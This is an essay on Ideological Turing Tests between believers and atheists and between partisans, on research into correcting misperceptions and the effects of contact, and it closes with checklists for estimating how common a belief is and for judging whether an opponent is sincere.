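In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco blames the Christians' success on her own questions in the atheist round, which she says were dull and made the answers easy to guess. Such questions let someone with a rough idea of atheism do as well as someone who knows it intimately.

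Libresco's entrants were volunteers who cared enough about religious argument to write eight answers for a blog. Caplan, who voted as a judge, wrote in a second post for Econlib (2011) that the answers were so credible that he suspected Libresco of drawing on unusually sophisticated Christians. Libresco may have been an unusual atheist, given her later conversion.

An impostor's score also depends on the judges. One Catholic did well because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would enjoy the webcomic SMBC. Caplan took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist. He took a long discussion of why God permits evil as a sign of a fake one, because he had rarely heard atheists dwell on it. A judge who commented on Libresco's article said he was most convinced by an entry that mentioned the writer's time in seminary, since he didn't expect an atheist to invent that.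 Relying on these clues favors entrants who know what judges expect or are willing to make up a life story.

Judges may also have a mistaken idea of their own side. Atheists need not agree about anything except that they do not believe in God, so a sincere atheist can easily seem odd to other atheists. One sincere atheist convinced only 36% of atheist judges. A Christian woman in the same contest convinced 61% of atheists that she was an atheist, but only 30% of Christians that she was a Christian. Her low score among Christians reflects the judges' idea of how a Christian sounds more than it reflects her faith. People project their views strongly onto their own group, so a judge may reject a real member who disagrees with them.

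### Harder questions

In 2012 Libresco asked more unusual questions, and the answers became more varied. Several atheists accused one another of being fakes or simply wrong. The judging was weaker that year, though. Each entry had its own survey, and the number of judges dropped sharply as readers got tired, according to Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2013). The judges were also volunteers, recruited through bloggers who promoted the test.

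The 2013 questions were about polyamory, euthanasia and literature, according to Patheos' *[Turing 2013] Christian Round Entries Index* (2013). Two Christians again did best with atheist judges, with 42% and 36% of the judges rating them "very likely atheist", but the five real atheists took the next five places, according to Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013). In the Christian round, three real Christians came first, with 77%, 58% and 43% of Christian judges rating them "very likely Christian". Three atheists followed, at 33%, 32% and 29%, but Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) shows that only 11% gave that rating to another real Christian.

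Real members ranked higher in 2013 than they had in the 2011 atheist round, which fits Libresco's explanation that easy questions had helped the impostors. With only 11 entries, the difference could also be due to who entered.

A 2015 round shows that a convincing answer may have little to do with religion. Libresco asked entrants which uncertain question they would most like to look up the answer to. A Christian professor, writing as a non-Christian, chose whether markets can provide law and property rights without a government. Patheos' *Sophisters, Economists, and Calculators Succeed on the Last ITT Question* reports that he convinced 67% of the non-Christian judges. A real atheist wrote that looking up the answer would be no use without the reasoning behind it, and convinced 28%. Only 36 non-Christians responded.

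### A convincing impression and an accurate picture

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a much larger test, in which the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". The researchers assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers were lying. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers earned a bonus for convincing most readers, and readers earned one for guessing correctly.

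Readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, even when the statements supposedly came from their own party. Strong partisans impersonated the other side as well as moderates did, and having friends or neighbours from the other party made little difference. The real and fake statements did differ, as a statistical program could tell them apart about 70% of the time.

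The test does not establish that the two parties understand each other, because the writers only had to produce a short statement and nobody could question them, although Caplan had intended questioning. Mastroianni also mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

A writer can pass the test by describing one believable member of a group, without knowing how common such people are. Daniel could fool every judge with a statement by a churchgoer who reads Genesis literally, and still greatly overestimate how many churchgoers read it that way. The good impersonations are therefore compatible with Ahler and Sood's finding that Americans greatly overestimate how many Republicans are evangelical and how many Democrats are atheist or agnostic.

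In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) had people rate arguments instead of guessing who sincerely held a view. They asked 600 British residents on opposite sides of three disputes to write three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if real supporters of the position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with each other's reasons. The pass rate was 71% for veganism, about 65% for Brexit and 54% for Covid-19 vaccines.

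The researchers edited out insults, which made the test easier to pass. For example, when one writer mocked people for thinking that vaccines would make them magnetic, the researchers changed the reason to "I think I will become magnetic". This was necessary to hide who had written it, but a person who can describe an opponent's view only with contempt has not quite understood it.

People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, but the difference was small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, the gap on immorality appeared to be 26 points under a stricter pass mark, but was only 2 points under the pass mark described above. People who said they often discussed the subject with opponents were no better at stating those opponents' reasons.

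Nobody seems to have used this design with believers and non-believers. It would suit them well because judges would not have to recognise a "typical" atheist. Ruth could write three reasons for disbelief, and atheists would say whether they agreed with them.

### Telling people the numbers

If misperceptions cause distrust, correcting them should reduce it. In *Finding the Faithless* (2011), Gervais reported that telling people atheists are common made them trust atheists more. The result was surprising because people usually feel more threatened by an out-group when they hear that it is large or growing.

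Mackey and colleagues describe evidence that, across 54 countries, believers were less prejudiced against atheists where there were more of them. In the main experiment, students at the University of British Columbia read either that about half of their fellow students were atheists or that about 5% were. Those who read the higher figure distrusted atheists less, by 0.41 standard deviations, but felt no warmer towards them. In another experiment, students who read about the growth of non-religion were slower to associate an atheist with words such as "deceitful" than students who had thought about their favourite food.

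Later attempts to repeat the main result failed. Koger (2018) found no effect in a master's thesis. Mackey and colleagues, who include Gervais, then ran three larger experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants learned that atheists made up either 33% or 3% of their university or of the country. The effects on distrust were 0.08, 0.00 and 0.09 standard deviations, all indistinguishable from zero.

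Participants had taken in the information. In the second experiment, those who read the 33% figure rated the statement "Atheists are very common" at 5.6 out of 7, against 2.2 for the others. Their beliefs about how common atheists are changed a great deal and their distrust did not, so the distrust probably rests on something else. The original result may have been due to chance, or it may have depended on its time and place. Canadian students around 2011 guessed that 11% of their fellow students were atheists, so 50% was much higher than they expected.

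Information about a group's size can also alarm people. Mackey and colleagues cite research in which Christians felt more threatened after reading that Christianity was declining in the United States. In their own third experiment, religious participants who read that atheists were common scored slightly higher on one measure of prejudice than those who read that atheists were rare (3.98 against 3.70 out of 7). Non-religious participants scored slightly lower. This was one of many comparisons, so the result may be due to chance.

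Correcting pluralistic ignorance can also have little effect. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) reports a study of 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People underestimated how many others believed that humans are changing the climate, by 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the true level of agreement had almost no effect on their willingness to act. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion, but the estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, and the plausible range included zero.

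The result suggests that members of a congregation with many private doubters might not start discussing their doubts after seeing a survey of the congregation. The comparison is loose, since doubters in a church may stay silent for fear of losing friends, and a survey would address that fear directly. A church that tried this should measure whether members speak more openly afterwards, as well as whether they remember the figure.

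### Correcting ideas about values and attitudes

Information about what atheists are like has worked better at reducing prejudice than information about how many there are. Simpson and Rios found in 2017 that emphasising atheists' compassion and concern for others reduced prejudice against them, and a follow-up in 2019 found the same. This fits their evidence that prejudiced Christians tend to think atheists lack compassion. Other attempts to improve atheists' moral reputation have failed, including one that presented morality as innate instead of religious. Examples of kind atheists may persuade people more than the argument that morality does not need religion.

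Some researchers have instead corrected people's ideas of what their opponents think of them. Experimental History summarises this work on Democrats and Republicans, who each overestimate how much the other side dislikes them. Those who overestimate it more are more willing to support undemocratic tactics. After learning what their opponents were really like, people saw the other side as less obstructive and liked it more.

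No trial appears to have tried to correct misperceptions between believers and non-believers, but the Belgian study of mutual ratings found one that could be corrected. Non-believers expected believers to rate their honesty lower than believers did. An experimenter could show non-believers the real ratings and see whether they became warmer toward believers. But if believers had rated them generously out of politeness, the ratings would be a less accurate guide to believers' views than what non-believers had expected. The experimenter should first check the ratings against a measure that politeness affects less.

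### Contact

People who report more contact with atheists tend to feel more warmly toward them. In Mackey and colleagues' three experiments, the correlation between warmth and reported contact was between 0.37 and 0.44. The correlation between warmth and the number of atheists people said they knew was 0.25.

Some of the link between knowing atheists and liking them must come from who was in the samples. Between 31% and 46% of participants were non-religious, and they probably know more atheists and like them more for reasons unrelated to contact. Believers who already like atheists may also be more willing to befriend them, and their atheist friends may be more willing to tell them they don't believe. A believer who seems hostile may know several atheists without realising it.

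Researchers can avoid these problems by running experiments in which they decide who has contact. LaBouff and Ledoux (2016) asked some people to imagine a pleasant conversation with an atheist and others just to think about atheists. Those who imagined the conversation distrusted atheists less and were more willing to help them. The researchers warned that participants may have guessed the expected result. Having a real conversation is also harder than imagining one, especially if the atheist is rude. A proper trial would randomly assign believers and non-believers to meet and question them again months later.

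Contact may make people like their opponents more without helping them understand their opponents' views more accurately. Brand and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from discussing a subject with opponents, and Mastroianni found little from living among them. A religious person could work beside an atheist for ten years, like him, and never ask why he doesn't believe in God.

### Arguing the other side's case

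Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, adapted Caplan's test as a way of reducing hostility. They had 203 students argue for their own side or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Some debated another student in an anonymous chat, and others only wrote a statement. Judges later voted on who had the best argument and who was pretending, and students earned more if they argued well and seemed sincere.

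Arguing the opposite side made students feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them. Of those who had written for the other side, about 60% felt warmer immediately afterwards and 38% did at a follow-up about two weeks later. Of those who had debated, somewhat under half felt warmer at first and about half did at the follow-up.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that debating has a more lasting effect than writing, but the evidence for this is weak. They did not randomly assign students to debate or write. The debates took place in 2023 and early 2024, while the writing sessions took place in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election, and included only 50 students. Among the debaters, those who argued the opposite side did not improve significantly more than those who argued their own, so part of the benefit may come from talking politely to anyone.

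Students who argued the other side also moved towards it, and this lasted until the follow-up. A churchgoer who spends an hour defending atheism might therefore become less sure of God, even if she has learned nothing new. Similarly, Epley and colleagues found that participants who gave a speech about the death penalty changed both their own views and what they believed God's views to be. People should know before they agree to take part that an exercise meant to improve understanding may also persuade them. Students who fooled the judges changed no more than those who didn't, so the benefit does not seem to depend on a convincing impression.

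None of the issues was religious, but the method addresses a gap in understanding that statistics and personal contact leave. Ruth can learn from a survey that 16% of Americans do not believe in God, and from lunch with Daniel that he is kind, but neither would show her why he thinks suffering in nature counts against a creator. The method requires her to state his argument and Daniel to judge whether she got it right.

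### Before judging how many people agree

The following steps have not been tested as a package, but each addresses an error that researchers have measured.

1. Name the people and the belief exactly. "Most people believe in God" could be about Americans or about humanity, and about the God of the Bible or any higher power.
2. Write down the share you think agrees and the share you think disagrees, and make them add up to 100. Asking only about one side can distort the answer.
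3. Look for a survey that put the same question to the same people. If it is a good one, use its figure, however many of your friends would say otherwise.
4. If there is no survey, ask some people whom you have picked at random, in private. Count yourself as one more, then add 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the total before dividing.
5. If you cannot ask anyone, remember that your own opinion alone justifies a guess of about two thirds at most. Then consider how your friends differ from the people you are guessing about.

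Suppose Ruth believes in hell and wants to know how many members of her church do too. She picks ten names from the membership list, and four of the ten tell her privately that they do. Counting herself, that makes 5 of 11, so by Laplace's rule of succession she should guess 6/13, or 46%. With a sample this small, her estimate could easily be off by 25 points in either direction, but it would stop her from assuming that everyone agrees with her.

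### Before judging whether an opponent is sincere

1. Decide what you are accusing the person of. Lying about a belief is different from deceiving oneself, failing to live up to a belief, or holding it against the evidence.
2. Write down the person's reasons in a few sentences and show them to the person. Revise them until the person accepts them as a fair statement.
3. Take the behaviour that makes you suspicious, and ask how likely it would be if the person were sincere and how likely if not. Only a difference between the two counts as evidence.
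4. Ask whether the same behaviour would make you doubt someone on your own side.
5. If nothing is left after this, accept what the person says about their own belief, and go back to arguing about whether it is true.

Suppose Ruth hears Daniel, a professed atheist, say "Thank God" when his daughter's scan comes back clear. Before this, she put the odds that he secretly believes at 1 to 20. If 90% of secret believers and 80% of sincere atheists would say such a thing, the odds rise to 1.125 to 20, and the probability rises from 4.8% to 5.3%. If she would also ignore a devout friend's "God knows" about the weather, she has even less reason to treat Daniel's remark as a sign of belief.
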